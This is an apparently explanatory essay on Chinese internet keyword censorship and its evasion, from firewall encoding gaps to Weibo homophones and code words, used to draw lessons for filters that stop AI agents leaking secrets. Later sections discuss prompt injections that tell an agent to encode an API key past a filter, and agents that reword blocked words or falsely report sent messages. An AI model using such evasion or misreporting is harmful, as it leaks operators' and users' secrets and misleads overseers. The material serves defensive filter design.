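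The ten-response rule protects well against scattered errors but much less against errors that come in bursts. If misses occurred independently, a blocked word would pass ten times in a row only about once in a million runs. But ten responses could arrive in under three seconds, so if the firewall sometimes stopped filtering a route for several seconds, the program could record a blocked word as permitted.

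The researchers also discovered by accident that the firewall had two keyword lists. It always blocked words on the shorter list, but blocked words on the longer one only if the English word "search" also appeared in the request's first line. For example, the Chinese word for the Buddhist wheel of dharma, which is part of Falun Gong's name, triggered a reset in an address containing "search" but not when "update" replaced "search". Of the 451 older keywords not written in traditional Chinese characters, the firewall typically blocked 15 in any request and 63 more only alongside "search".

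None of the 10,000 other common English words they tried had this effect, and neither did three Chinese words for searching. The distance between "search" and the keyword made no difference, even with 32,768 characters of padding. Rambert and colleagues interpreted the longer list as an attempt to stop people from looking for material on sites that the firewall had not already blocked outright. A filter on an agent could use context similarly, for example by blocking a customer's name only in messages to outside addresses. Such a rule reduces false alarms but gives an attacker another way to evade the filter.

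Filtering also depended on location. Requests between two machines in mainland China were not filtered. Most routes across the border were filtered in similar ways, but a few had little or no filtering. On one of these, a client in Pittsburgh could send any of the test words to a server in Shanghai. Rambert and colleagues could not tell whether someone had switched off the filter there or it was overloaded.

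The finding about domestic traffic no longer holds everywhere. *A Wall Behind A Wall*, which reports measurements from November 2023 to March 2025, describes a separate firewall in Henan province that inspects traffic leaving the province. The Henan firewall matches site names instead of keywords. Over the study it blocked 4.2 million domains, more than five times as many as the national firewall, partly because it used some very broad rules, including one that covered every address ending in ".com.au".

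### Which positions and encodings the firewall checked

To test how thoroughly the firewall inspected a request, Rambert and colleagues put a forbidden keyword in one part of it and random characters in the others. They used the 15 keywords that the firewall blocked in any request and repeated the test daily for five days. In each part, they tried the keyword as plain text, in percent-encoding, and in whichever encoding the technical standards prescribe for that part.

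| Part of the request | Plain or percent-coded keyword | Keyword in the standard encoding for that part |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Detected | Detected (percent-coding) |
| Host header | Detected | Missed (internationalised domain name) |
| Cookie header | Missed | Missed (quoted-printable) |
| Custom header | Missed | Missed (Base64) |
| Body | Missed | Same as plain text |

The firewall's clearest failure to undo an encoding was in the Host header. Domain names can use only a limited set of characters, so every browser converts a Chinese site name into a string of letters and digits that starts with "xn--". The firewall did not reverse this conversion, though it did recognise percent-coded site names, which browsers do not normally send.

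Rambert and colleagues also concluded that the firewall did not decode Base64 or quoted-printable, an encoding common in e-mail. Their test gives weaker support for this conclusion because those two encodings appeared only in the custom header and the cookie, where the firewall missed plain keywords as well. The encoded keywords got through, but the firewall might have decoded them in a position that it did inspect.

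The firewall also matched site names crudely. It blocked any Host header containing "falundafa.org", the address of a Falun Gong website, even inside a longer name that belonged to a different domain. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes the same mistake in another of the firewall's filters, where a rule against "torproject.org", the website of an anonymity tool, also matched "mentorproject.org". Broad rules of this kind made more than 41,000 unrelated websites unreachable.

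The censors have since corrected most of these rules. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) tested about a billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023 and found that nine of the ten worst rules now required a dot before the forbidden name. A rule with the dot still blocks "www.torproject.org" but no longer blocks "mentorproject.org". An operator can prevent many false alarms in the same way, by matching a listed word only as a whole word, but anyone can then get past the rule by attaching extra letters to the word.

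### How 68 substrings blocked 1,221 phrases

Using one client in Beijing, Rambert and colleagues found that 1,221 terms from the chat-app lists were blocked. Many were long phrases with parts in common, such as "the truth about June 4th in China", which refers to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The researchers used an algorithm to identify which part of a phrase causes the block, and found that 68 substrings explained all 1,221 cases. The two characters for "June Fourth" accounted for more than half of the cases.

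A short denylist can therefore cover many phrases if people have to use the same few words to discuss a subject. An agent's operator can likewise filter for a project's code name, since most documents about the project will contain it. But such a list has very little redundancy, so a writer who finds a substitute for "June Fourth" escapes the rule behind more than half of those blocked phrases.

The 68 substrings also mean that the censors may have changed far fewer entries each week than the study's figures suggest. Rambert and colleagues repeated their tests every week for a month and reported a median of 270 additions and 400 removals a week, or 440 and 680 if terms blocked only alongside "search" are included. With about 1,200 blocked terms in total, a large part of the list would have changed every week if each term were a separate entry. But a single change to the entry for "June Fourth"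 could switch more than 600 test phrases on or off.

The number of recorded changes also varied widely between clients. The Guangzhou client recorded only one or two over the month, while the Beijing clients recorded tens each week, Shanghai hundreds and Pittsburgh almost a thousand. In the main test, the clients inside mainland China had found nearly identical sets of blocked words, which suggests that the same list applied to all of them. A real change to that list should then have appeared in all their results. The stable results from Guangzhou therefore suggest that much of the apparent change elsewhere came from shifting routes, or from bursts of missed blocks that the ten-response rule could not exclude.

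The evidence for change over several years is stronger. The firewall still consistently blocked 78 of the 451 older keywords not in traditional characters. It also blocked about 8 of the 218 in traditional characters, for a total of roughly 86 of 669. This is consistent with the paper's statement that the censors had replaced over 85% of the list since 2014. The keywords still blocked concerned topics that have long been sensitive, such as the Tiananmen protests and tools for evading censorship. Newly blocked terms included "Coronavirus" and "Remdesivir", a drug used against Covid-19.

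Some of the older keywords may still have been filtered on particular websites. Chu had found such site-specific rules in 2014, and Rambert and colleagues tested on their own domains, where a rule specific to Wikipedia would seem to have been deleted. Still, a difference this large over six years is hard to explain unless the censors replaced much of the list. Censors have to notice each new controversy and choose words for it. An operator with a list of known credentials has an easier job, because the system that issues a new key can add it to the filter automatically.

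### Three causes of a miss

A listed keyword can get past a filter because the filter doesn't inspect that channel, fails to undo an encoding, or is overloaded. Measurements of China's firewall include examples of all three, and an agent's operator is better placed than the censors to fix some of these problems.

The firewall did not look for keywords in cookies, request bodies or server replies. In brief tests, it also ignored keywords sent through two older text protocols, telnet and IRC. Newer work shows that coverage still varies by channel, at least for site names. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues compared the firewall's blocklists for four protocols in January 2025. About 40,000 names were on all four lists, only 24% of the names that were on at least one.

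An operator can fix most of this. Encryption hides a request's contents from the national firewall, which has separate rules for encrypted traffic, but the operator runs the software around the agent and can check a message before that software encrypts it. Finding every route by which data can leave is harder. If Mara Lindqvist's software supplier had a filter on its agent that checked only web addresses, as the firewall largely did, the filter would catch her API key in a link but miss it in a submitted form. An accidental leak can easily happen through a form, so this gap matters even without an attacker.

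Operators can also partly fix a filter's failure to decode text before checking it. The firewall missed internationalised domain names, which follow a public standard that every browser applies. An operator can list the encodings that the agent's own tools produce and have the filter reverse each one. This also helps catch accidental leaks, because ordinary software encodes data without anyone trying to hide it. E-mail programs, for instance, convert attachments to Base64. The list cannot cover private encodings, so some encoded text can still get past the filter.

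**Filter overloaded.** The evidence for this cause has grown much stronger since 2007. Zohaib and colleagues studied how the firewall treats QUIC, a newer web protocol that encrypts even its first packet, though with a key that any observer can work out. The firewall needs computing power to decrypt that packet and read the site's name. Over a week in November 2024, its blocking rate peaked in the early morning and was lowest during the day. The researchers then sent it extra QUIC packets, and it blocked fewer forbidden connections as the load increased, while their uncensored control traffic continued to arrive.

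That experiment shows that overload causes the firewall to miss some QUIC traffic, whereas the daily pattern alone could have had other explanations. Overload is also the likely reason the keyword filter misses traffic, but nobody has run the same test there. The firewall fails open, so it lets through traffic it has no time to check. If it failed closed, it would cut off a large share of the country's international traffic at busy hours.

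An agent sends far less data than a national firewall handles, and most of its messages can wait a second. Its operator can therefore have the filter fail closed, blocking any message it has not finished checking, though the agent then halts whenever the filter breaks down. Letting unchecked messages through is riskier than an average miss rate suggests, because software often retries a failed connection automatically. If a filter missed a quarter of leaks at random, at least one of three attempts to send the same leak would get through 58% of the time.

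## How keyword lists and evasions change over time in chat, games and social media

Outsiders cannot read the keyword list of China's national firewall, so researchers have had to infer its contents. Chinese internet companies also run their own keyword filters, because they are legally responsible for what their users write. Some companies stored the list inside the program on the user's computer or phone, where researchers could extract all of it and track how it changed from day to day. These lists contain both sensitive words and many of the misspellings and nicknames that people used to get around the filter.

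### Lists extracted from chat programs and games

TOM-Skype was a version of Skype for the Chinese market, run as a joint venture with the Chinese company TOM Online. The program downloaded an encrypted keyword list and checked chat messages against it. In *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures* (2011), Knockel, Crandall and Saia describe how they decrypted the list. They redirected the download to their own server so they could give the program any list they liked. They already knew the program blocked one English swear word, so they deleted half of the encrypted entries at a time until they found the one for that word. They then worked out the encryption rule by altering entries and watching which words the program blocked.

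The older versions downloaded 442 keywords. The newest had a second list of 158 entries used only for surveillance. When a message matched an entry, the program reported it to the company without blocking it. All but seven of those entries concerned the demolition of homes in Beijing. An agent's operator makes a similar choice by setting a filter to flag messages instead of blocking them. The data still gets out, but the sender gets no sign that anything matched.

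In a longer study, *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues tracked the keyword lists of TOM-Skype and another chat program, Sina UC, until January 2013, a period of 21 months for TOM-Skype. The 88 lists they collected contained 4,256 different keywords, and only 138 (3.2%) appeared in both companies' lists. They concluded that the authorities probably give companies general guidance about topics and let them choose the words.

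Mobile games show the same variety on a larger scale. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), a notice from a University of Toronto research group, describes a study of more than 200 games, whose makers have to submit their keyword lists to regulators. The lists contained more than 183,000 different keywords in total, according to Lantern, an online database that summarises censorship research. Lantern also reports that lists tended to be more alike when games had the same developer or publisher, while a shared city, province or genre made no significant difference. Even the link with developers was weak, with a correlation of 0.17, so most of the variation between lists had some other source.

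Some keywords in the game lists were copied from other lists. The researchers found formatting codes in the wrong type of file, as happens when someone pastes a list from one program into another, and Lantern's summary says they traced some of these codes to a list leaked from the chat program QQ in 2004. The game lists also lacked keywords about the current events that chat apps were censoring in 2016 and 2017. A company that needs a list to get a licence has a reason to submit a long one, but less reason to keep it up to date. An operator who installs a vendor's default denylist to satisfy an auditor has similar incentives.

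WeChat, China's most popular chat app, checks messages on its own servers, so researchers cannot extract its keyword list from the app. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested WeChat with 26,821 keywords previously found in other Chinese apps. WeChat blocked 174 of them in group chats, less than 1%. In chats between two people, it blocked only two, both spellings of "Falun Gong", and two months later it blocked neither. The small overlap could have several causes besides different views of what is sensitive. For example, the sample included thousands of words about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling, and WeChat blocked only one of them.

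An operator will therefore probably get little use from another organisation's list of sensitive topics. Credential formats are easier to share, because every AWS key of a given type starts with the same letters.

### Misspellings and code words on the lists

Chinese speakers often refer to the Tiananmen killings of 4 June 1989 as "six four". Crandall and colleagues found that the chat programs' lists also contained "VI IV", "32x2", "May 35th" and "March 96th". The last two reach 4 June by counting past the end of an earlier month. May has 31 days, so a 35th of May would be 4 June. For the disgraced politician Bo Xilai, the lists included versions of his name in other characters that sound the same, one version with a circle in place of a character, and a phrase containing "not thick", because "Bo" can mean "thin".

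Knockel and colleagues found that TOM-Skype's list included "Oscar best actor winner", a nickname for Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, who had appeared to cry insincerely on television. A censor is unlikely to have thought of this nickname or "March 96th" without seeing someone else use it. The presence of a simple homophone on a list does not prove that anyone had used it, because a censor could guess it in advance.

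Knockel and colleagues derived the Neologism Conjecture from such entries. It holds that a new word lets people discuss a banned subject fairly freely until the censors learn of the word and ban it too. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, and doubted that it held for subjects with very many possible names. They had also seen "32 + 32" and "8 squared" used for 64 on web forums, and anyone who knows arithmetic can produce more.

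Some writers evaded the list by altering forbidden phrases rather than inventing new words. One entry was a sentence from instructions for protesters, telling them to hold a microphone to indicate liberty. In July 2011, a Google search for the exact sentence found only nine results, but Knockel and colleagues found other copies of the instructions in which someone had split the forbidden phrases with dashes or paraphrased them. They took the small number of exact copies as a hint that censorship works, though nobody knows how widely the instructions would have spread without it.

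### Late additions and expired entries

Censors sometimes updated the lists within days of an event. On 18 March 2012 the son of a senior Communist Party official died in a Ferrari crash, and three days later TOM-Skype's operators added 24 related keywords. They added terms about a religious group on the day the media reported the arrest of 500 of its members. Other additions came much later. Two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, but the operators did not add terms about the crash until eight months later, just after the official who had overseen the rescue was promoted.

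Some of the delay may have been office routine. The operators added terms about the Ferrari crash, the train crash and a Tibetan monk who had set himself on fire all on 21 March 2012, which suggests that they made changes in batches. In September 2012 they added keywords about an island dispute with Japan but mistakenly encrypted them with an outdated method, so the program could not use them. They repeated the update the next day with the same error, and those entries still did not work four months later. An agent's operator can catch a failure like this by sending a harmless test string through the filter after every update.

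Crandall and colleagues measured how much each list had changed by comparing its first and last versions using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of entries the two versions share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. If two versions have 442 entries each and share 73 of them, the coefficient is 73 ÷ 811, or 0.09. Nine of the eleven lists scored 0.09 or less. These scores overstate the turnover because several lists had shrunk to a single keyword, which pushes the coefficient close to zero even if nobody added new entries. But two TOM-Skype lists that still had hundreds of keywords scored 0.03 and 0.09, so their operators had replaced most of the entries in under two years.

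WeChat's operators also removed many blocklist entries once an event had passed. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, studied the Communist Party Congress of October 2017. They sent the text of news articles about the congress to a group chat and checked whether a Chinese account received it. When a message failed to arrive, they deleted half of it and tried again, and kept cutting until every remaining character was necessary for the block. They could test only about 230 articles a day because WeChat had banned test accounts that sent messages too quickly, but they still found 531 blocked sets of keywords. About a year after the congress, 75.7% of these no longer triggered a block.

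During the coronavirus outbreak, the list grew much faster. Citizen Lab found 132 blocked combinations in January 2020 and another 384 in the first half of February, according to BuzzFeed News' *China’s Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January*. Some blocks lasted only days and others lasted months, a Citizen Lab researcher said in the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*.

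Entries on an agent's denylist are needed for different lengths of time. An operator can delete the entry for a planned merger when the company announces it, and the entry for an API key once the key stops working, but a customer's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life.

### Rules that need several words together

Of the 174 entries that Citizen Lab found on WeChat in 2016, 79 were combinations, which block a message only if it contains every component, in any order. One combined "six four", "student" and "democracy movement". WeChat delivered each of these when a user sent it alone, but blocked a harmless message in which a student gave 4 June as a birthday and mentioned a book on democracy movements. The other 95 entries were phrases that had to appear intact. WeChat blocked "June 4 Memorial", for example, but delivered a sentence that mentioned June 4 and a memorial separately.

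Adding components to a rule reduces false alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless messages mention June 4, 5% mention students and 0.1% mention democracy movements. If the three occurred independently, a rule requiring all of them would stop only one harmless message in two million. Related words tend to appear together, so the rule would actually stop more than that. Adding components also makes the rule easier to evade, because a writer only has to disguise one of them.

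Ruan and colleagues found that WeChat blocked harmless discussion even when it used combination rules, including neutral references to government policy around the congress and text that could have been favourable to the Party. They attributed this partly to companies' incentives, since the government can fine a company or revoke its licence for missing forbidden content. An operator of an AI agent who fears a data breach much more than a lost e-mail has a similar incentive to write broad rules.

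In the earlier example of Mara Lindqvist, the bakery owner, the supplier could block any message that contains both "Lindqvist" and "divorce" while allowing either word alone. This rule would stop an agent that pasted in the whole record, but it would miss a summary that calls her "the owner of a Leeds bakery". It would also miss an agent that named her in one message and mentioned the divorce in the next, which could easily happen without anyone trying to hide anything.

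### Coded names on Weibo

In *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson followed 280,250 users of the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo for 44 days in the spring of 2013 and identified 37 topics that corresponded to real events. They found new "morphs" (words or phrases that people use in place of the original) in 11 of the topics.

The most heavily censored topic concerned an official who wore an expensive watch after an earthquake in Lushan county. Weibo deleted 82% of the posts about him. Users called him "brother watch-print", "brother wisdom" and "Lushan secretary". Substitute names like these, known as morphs, appeared in 63–97% of posts and comments in the two most censored topics, depending on the group of users, but were very uncommon in moderately censored topics.

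The second topic was a taxi driver's claim to have met President Xi Jinping. At first the driver's name and the morph "Beijing taxi driver" were equally popular. About ten hours after Weibo began deleting posts with the name, use of the morph rose sharply. Few users had switched, since in general only about 9% wrote both an original word and a morph. The change came from newcomers who used the morph from the start. Chen and colleagues warn that this is a single example and that something other than the deletions may have caused the rise.

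The high percentages probably overstate deliberate evasion. "Beijing taxi driver" is also the obvious way to refer to a man whose name few people know. Most of the data came from comments, where Chen and colleagues never saw Weibo censor political content, so many people used morphs where they had no censorship to evade.

A morph has to be obscure enough to escape the filter and clear enough for readers to understand. Readers often work out the meaning from context, and software can do the same. A new nickname for an official tends to appear alongside the same places, events and colleagues as the official's name, so a program can look for names with similar surroundings, much as ConceptDoppler looked for related terms in Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues cite a similar method, published by Huang and colleagues in 2013, which uses a graph to find the original name behind a Weibo morph. Such methods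 need examples of the nickname in use, which are plentiful when thousands of people use it but almost absent when two friends agreed on it in private.

### Human review behind the filter

Weibo deleted most of the Lushan posts even though most of the discussion used morphs in place of the official's usual names, so a list of those names is unlikely to explain all the deletions. Researchers suspect that Weibo employs thousands of people to read posts after they appear.

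The timing of deletions supports this. Zhu and colleagues (2013) followed about 3,500 users they considered sensitive and collected more than two million posts over two months in 2012. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (Ng, Feldman and Peng, 2020) reports that, in that study, nearly 30% of the posts Weibo eventually censored disappeared within 5–30 minutes and nearly 90% within 24 hours. Ng and colleagues suggest that software made the quick deletions and people made the later ones. Speed alone can't confirm this, because a person can react within minutes and a program can search old posts after someone updates its list.

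Chen and colleagues measured to the minute how long deleted posts stayed up in a smaller sample. Of the posts that Weibo deleted, about half of those by celebrities disappeared within an hour, compared with less than a fifth of those by ordinary commenters. Weibo may have watched celebrities more closely, or celebrities may have written more objectionable posts.

Stronger evidence that Weibo judges more than keywords is that it treats posts with the same keyword differently. Ng and colleagues collected about 41,000 posts containing sensitive search terms in late 2018, and Weibo censored only 952 of them, or 2.3%. It deleted one about two Taiwanese girls chatting freely about an election, and kept another that quoted American praise for Taiwan's democracy. Among posts that got through, a sensitive word was therefore a poor predictor of removal. The sample leaves out anything that a filter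 stopped before publication, so it cannot show how often keywords alone led to a block.

Outsiders find these decisions hard to predict. Ng and colleagues asked 37 people which of 800 posts Weibo would censor. They picked 24% of the posts it had censored and 16% of those it had left up, and they often disagreed with one another. Researchers also disagree about the censors' criteria. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) argue that censors target posts that could bring people onto the streets, including posts that support the government. Miller (2019), whom Ruan and colleagues cite, found that Weibo censored political humour and criticism of the government at similar rates. An operator who wants people to review an agent's messages would need to give them clearer instructions than "stop anything confidential".

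Reviewers who see only the messages a filter flags cannot find the leaks it misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the filter stopped nine of the ten leaks and about a hundred harmless messages. A reviewer could release the harmless messages but would never see the tenth leak. To catch it, reviewers would also have to read some of the messages the filter did not flag, as Weibo's reviewers seem to do.

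Weibo can also delete a post an hour after it appears and still reduce its audience. An attacker who gets an API key from an agent may have time to use it within an hour, though the operator can then cancel the key. A disclosed diagnosis cannot be taken back, so a reviewer has to approve messages containing facts like that before the agent sends them, which slows the agent to the reviewer's reading speed.

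### The arms race and who pays for it

In these studies, censors ban a word, people use a variant, censors list the variant, and people move to a new one. This sequence can repeat many times. The burden falls on different people at each step, and it changes when the secret is a random string and the receiver is a machine.

| Step | A banned topic in a community | An API key and a prepared attacker |
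|---|---|---|
| Ban | The censor adds a word, and everyone who used it has to find another | The operator registers the key, often automatically |
| Variant | One person invents it, and every reader has to learn it | The attacker picks an encoding and programs a server to undo it |
| Listing | The censor finds the variant in public posts and may block innocent uses of it | The operator has to discover the encoding, then adds a decoder that works for every key |
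| New variant | The community has to learn again | The attacker changes the instructions and the server's program |

In a community, the cycle of blocking and evasion often stops because one side loses interest. WeChat removed most of its congress rules after the event, so people no longer needed code words for those subjects. The cycle can also stop because companies neglect their lists, as the game companies did when they kept copying old ones. Or it can stop when people choose a variant so common that banning it would block too much ordinary conversation, or so obscure that readers no longer understand it.

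The comparison with API keys is weakest at the listing step. A code word has to spread in public to be useful, so a censor can learn it by reading public posts. But only the attacker and the agent need to know an attacker's encoding, and a successful leak may leave nothing unusual in the filter's records. The operator's best chance of discovering the encoding is to check what the agent read. A prompt injection has to tell the agent how to disguise the key, so a log of incoming web pages and e-mails may contain the instructions.

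Some attackers will copy each other's methods and so face part of the community's problem. A published attack that relies on Base64 stops working against every filter that can decode Base64, as GitHub's secret scanner can. The decoder covers all keys at once and causes few false alarms. Blocking a known encoding is therefore much easier for the operator than blocking nicknames is for a censor, who needs a separate entry for each nickname and may block innocent posts with each one. But this works only against attackers who reuse known encodings. An attacker can switch to a new encoding without the delay a community faces while its readers learn a new nickname.

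The operator can also change the secret that the filter protects, which censors cannot do with a topic such as the 4 June crackdown in China. An operator can replace an API key every day, so a key leaked through an encoding that nobody has discovered soon becomes useless.

A keyword list can fall out of date even when leaks are accidental and nobody is trying to evade the filter. Suppose a company blocks "Project Heron", the code name of a planned merger, and its staff start calling the deal "the bird" in their notes. An agent that reads those notes may use the nickname in an e-mail to a supplier. The operator therefore has to keep up with the staff's vocabulary, much as a censor keeps up with slang.

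An agent may also rephrase a blocked message if its scaffolding reports what went wrong. In 2013, some WeChat users received a warning that named the restricted keyword. Citizen Lab found that by 2016 the app dropped such messages without telling the sender or the recipient. If an operator copies the early warning, the model may change the named word to complete its task. If the operator drops messages silently, the agent isn't told which word was blocked, but it may tell its user that it sent an e-mail that was never sent. The operator can avoid both problems by having the scaffolding report only that the message was not sent, and by making the agent stop until a person has reviewed the message.

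## A field experiment with homophones and the cost of blocking more

A homophone stops working once it is popular enough for a censor to notice it and add it to the list of blocked words. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested a program meant to avoid this by picking a homophone at random each time, in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*. They posted the altered text on Weibo, recorded what the site did with the posts, and estimated how much harmless text Weibo would have to block or read to catch them.

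### Random substitutes built from common characters

Chinese has many more characters than syllables. In a sample of 11.7 million public Weibo posts, the researchers counted 12,166 different characters but only 419 distinct sounds, ignoring tone. The program uses this overlap to replace a banned word:

1. For each character in the word, it finds every character with the same sound and ranks them by how often they appear in the sample.
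2. It combines these characters into possible substitutes and gives the highest scores to those made of common characters.
3. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring substitutes and picks one at random.

One substitute for *zhèngfǔ*, "government", is a pair of characters pronounced *zhèng fū*. The pair has no meaning, but a reader who sounds it out can guess the intended word. If the banned term has four or five characters, the program keeps only two or three characters of the substitute. Longer strings rarely occur by chance, so Weibo could ban them without affecting many other posts.

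Random substitution alone would not defeat a blocklist. Twenty substitutes for each of the study's 422 keywords come to about 8,400 entries, which a computer can easily search for. The censor does have to ban all 20 substitutes instead of one, and the substitutes use common characters so that each ban would also block innocent posts in which the same characters occur together.

### What Weibo did with the posts

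The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and made a second version of each, with homophones in place of the sensitive words. They submitted both versions from 12 new accounts and checked every minute for 48 hours whether another account could see them.

| Outcome | Original posts | Homophone versions |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
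| Deleted while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared along with the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Among the posts that Weibo deleted individually, the homophone versions lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. The difference is statistically significant, but it compares 177 homophone posts with only 31 originals and leaves out the 195 originals that disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the accounts. Over the full 48 hours, about 41% of the visible posts of each kind disappeared, so using homophones made no significant difference to whether a post survived.

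The homophones may have helped more posts appear in the first place, but the paper's counts conflict. Its table lists 576 homophone versions that became visible, significantly more than the 552 originals that did. According to its text, 46 homophone versions never appeared, which would leave 562, and the difference between 562 and 552 could easily be due to chance.

More than half of the original posts stayed up, although Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that Weibo was more lenient because the new accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old. Weibo deleted a larger share of the more recent posts, which supports the explanation that old topics mattered.

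### How much readers understood

For the second experiment, the researchers paid 22 native Chinese speakers to read the altered posts, and three people read each post. The readers reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and at least two of the three readers understood the post for 605 of the 608 posts.

"Understood" here means the reader reported no difficulty. Readers knew from the instructions that homophones had replaced some words, but they recovered all the original keywords in only 30% of readings, and at least half in 60%. Many people evidently followed a post without working out every banned word. The researchers argue that a writer's real followers would do better, because they know the writer and the current topics.

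An agent could use substitutes this loose to leak a fact such as a planned merger, which a reader can work out from context, but not an API key, which the reader needs character for character.

### The estimate of 20 million posts a day

To estimate how many ordinary posts a ban on the substitutes would affect, the researchers counted how often the substitutes already appeared. In the sample of 11.7 million posts, the average was 5,510 posts per keyword. Weibo users wrote about 100 million posts a day, roughly 8.5 times the sample, so the daily figure would be about 47,000 per keyword. A reviewer who reads 50 posts a minute would need 15.7 hours to check them. Multiplying 47,000 by 422 keywords gives about 20 million posts, or a fifth of Weibo's daily total.

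The paper presents 47,000 as the number of false matches per keyword, but its calculation divides by the number of substitutes, so the figure is for only one of a keyword's 20 substitutes. Banning all 20 would match about 940,000 posts a day, which would take 313 hours to review. For all 422 keywords, the total would be almost 400 million matches, four times the number of posts, so many posts must match substitutes for several keywords and be counted more than once. The share of posts that Weibo would have to stop could be well above or below a fifth.

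The estimate also relies on averages. If a few very common character pairs cause most of the false matches, Weibo could exempt those pairs and ban the rest with far fewer false matches. Some of the 422 keywords may also not have been on Weibo's list. The researchers took 43 from popular searches on a site that republishes censored posts, and inferred the others from how often they appeared in censored posts compared with ordinary ones. When the researchers submitted the 608 original posts, Weibo refused only 7 outright.

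The labour cost estimate assumes that a person reads every match. Weibo could reduce the number of matches by requiring a second sensitive word in the same post, as WeChat's combination rules do. A language model could now do much of the reading, since people in the second experiment could often infer the missing word from its context. But Weibo would still have to pay for the model and accept its mistakes.

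### The Scunthorpe problem

In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Engineers now call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Matching only whole words prevents this error, but it does not help when a blocked word also has an innocent meaning. In 2006, a filter blocked a Manchester man's e-mails complaining to his council about a planning application because they contained the word "erection". In 2013, a company based in China lost its web connections while transferring files named after the Swedish city of Falun. An employee blamed the national firewall's rules against Falun Gong, and the company solved the problem by renaming the files.

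A filter that replaces text can do damage that is harder to notice. In 2001, Yahoo's e-mail service began replacing certain programming terms to stop malicious code. One rule changed "eval" to "review", which turned "medieval" into "medireview". A masking filter on an agent can corrupt a document in the same way, and the recipient may not notice the change.

Operators can exempt known false matches. After a public wireless network in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name, the town added the name to a list of permitted words. But someone has to notice each mistake first, and an agent may not report that a filter has stopped its message.

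### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent sends 1,000,000 outputs, of which 10 contain a leak. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 9 of the leaks and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless outputs. Its precision, the share of blocked outputs that contain a leak, is less than 1%.

Better recall would hardly change the precision, since catching all 10 leaks would still leave about 1,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. Precision is low because the base rate, the proportion of outputs that contain a leak, is low. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of leaks than real traffic, which makes a filter look more precise than it will be in use.

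Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, measured this effect using more than 54 million ordinary connections from a university network. They trained a detector to find traffic disguised with obfs4, a tool that makes connections to the Tor anonymity network look like random data, by measuring how random each connection looked. It caught 98% of the disguised connections and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary ones. With equal numbers of both, 95% of the connections it flagged were disguised, but with 1,000 ordinary connections for every disguised one, only 2% were.

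The detector's false alarm rate was also higher for less common services. It wrongly flagged 19% of connections to ports outside the thousand most used. An operator who tests a filter only on an agent's most frequent messages could likewise miss the unusual messages that the filter wrongly blocks most often.

Adjusting the detector by hand to fit obfs4 greatly improved its precision but reduced its recall to 47%. When the researchers then changed the disguise slightly, the adjusted detector detected nothing. They had more success combining evidence from many connections to the same server. After at most 38 connections per server, a neural network identified every disguised server with no false alarms.

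An agent's operator could also combine evidence, for example by counting suspicious messages to each outside address. That could expose an attacker who extracts data slowly, but not one who needs only a single message.

### How the firewall blocked random-looking traffic

China's national firewall used a rule against random-looking traffic on a large scale. Some tools for evading censorship encrypt every byte they send, so a filter has no recognisable header to match. In November 2021, the firewall began blocking these connections. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the firewall's rules by sending test messages from China to servers in the United States.

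The firewall examined the first data packet from the user's computer and blocked the connection unless at least one of these exemptions applied:

- On average, no more than 3.4 or at least 4.6 of the eight bits in each byte were 1s.
- The first six bytes were all printable characters, meaning unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.
- More than half of all the bytes were printable.
- The packet contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
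- The packet began like TLS or HTTP, the usual protocols for encrypted and unencrypted web traffic.

The first exemption is a crude test of randomness, because random bytes contain four 1s on average. The researchers found it by sending messages made of one repeated byte. The firewall blocked the messages for 40 of the 256 possible bytes, all with exactly four 1s. It let through the other 30 bytes with four 1s, which are all printable characters, and this led the researchers to the exemptions for text. Text in Chinese characters was not exempt, and the firewall blocked the samples they sent.

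To estimate how much legitimate traffic the rules would block, Wu and colleagues applied them to copies of 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have stopped about 0.6% of them, or 9.7 million. Many of the matches appeared to be false. The researchers expected few people on that network to be evading Chinese censorship, and 479,000 of the flagged connections began with the same six bytes, which would almost never happen with truly random data.

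The firewall limited the damage in two ways. It applied the rules only to certain ranges of internet addresses, mostly at companies that rent out servers, where people often run tools for evading censorship. About 98% of the 5.5 million addresses in the researchers' final sample were unaffected. The firewall also blocked only 26.3% of matching connections within the affected ranges, apparently at random. Wu and colleagues suggest that this reduced false alarms and saved computing power.

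Random sampling works for a censor because people who use these tools connect repeatedly. With a 26.3% chance each time, the firewall would block at least one of ten connections 95% of the time. After blocking a connection, it stopped further connections to the same port on that server for up to three minutes. An operator who checked only 26.3% of an agent's outputs would miss a single leaked key almost three times in four. Restricting the rule to risky destinations is more useful, because the operator still checks every message sent to them.

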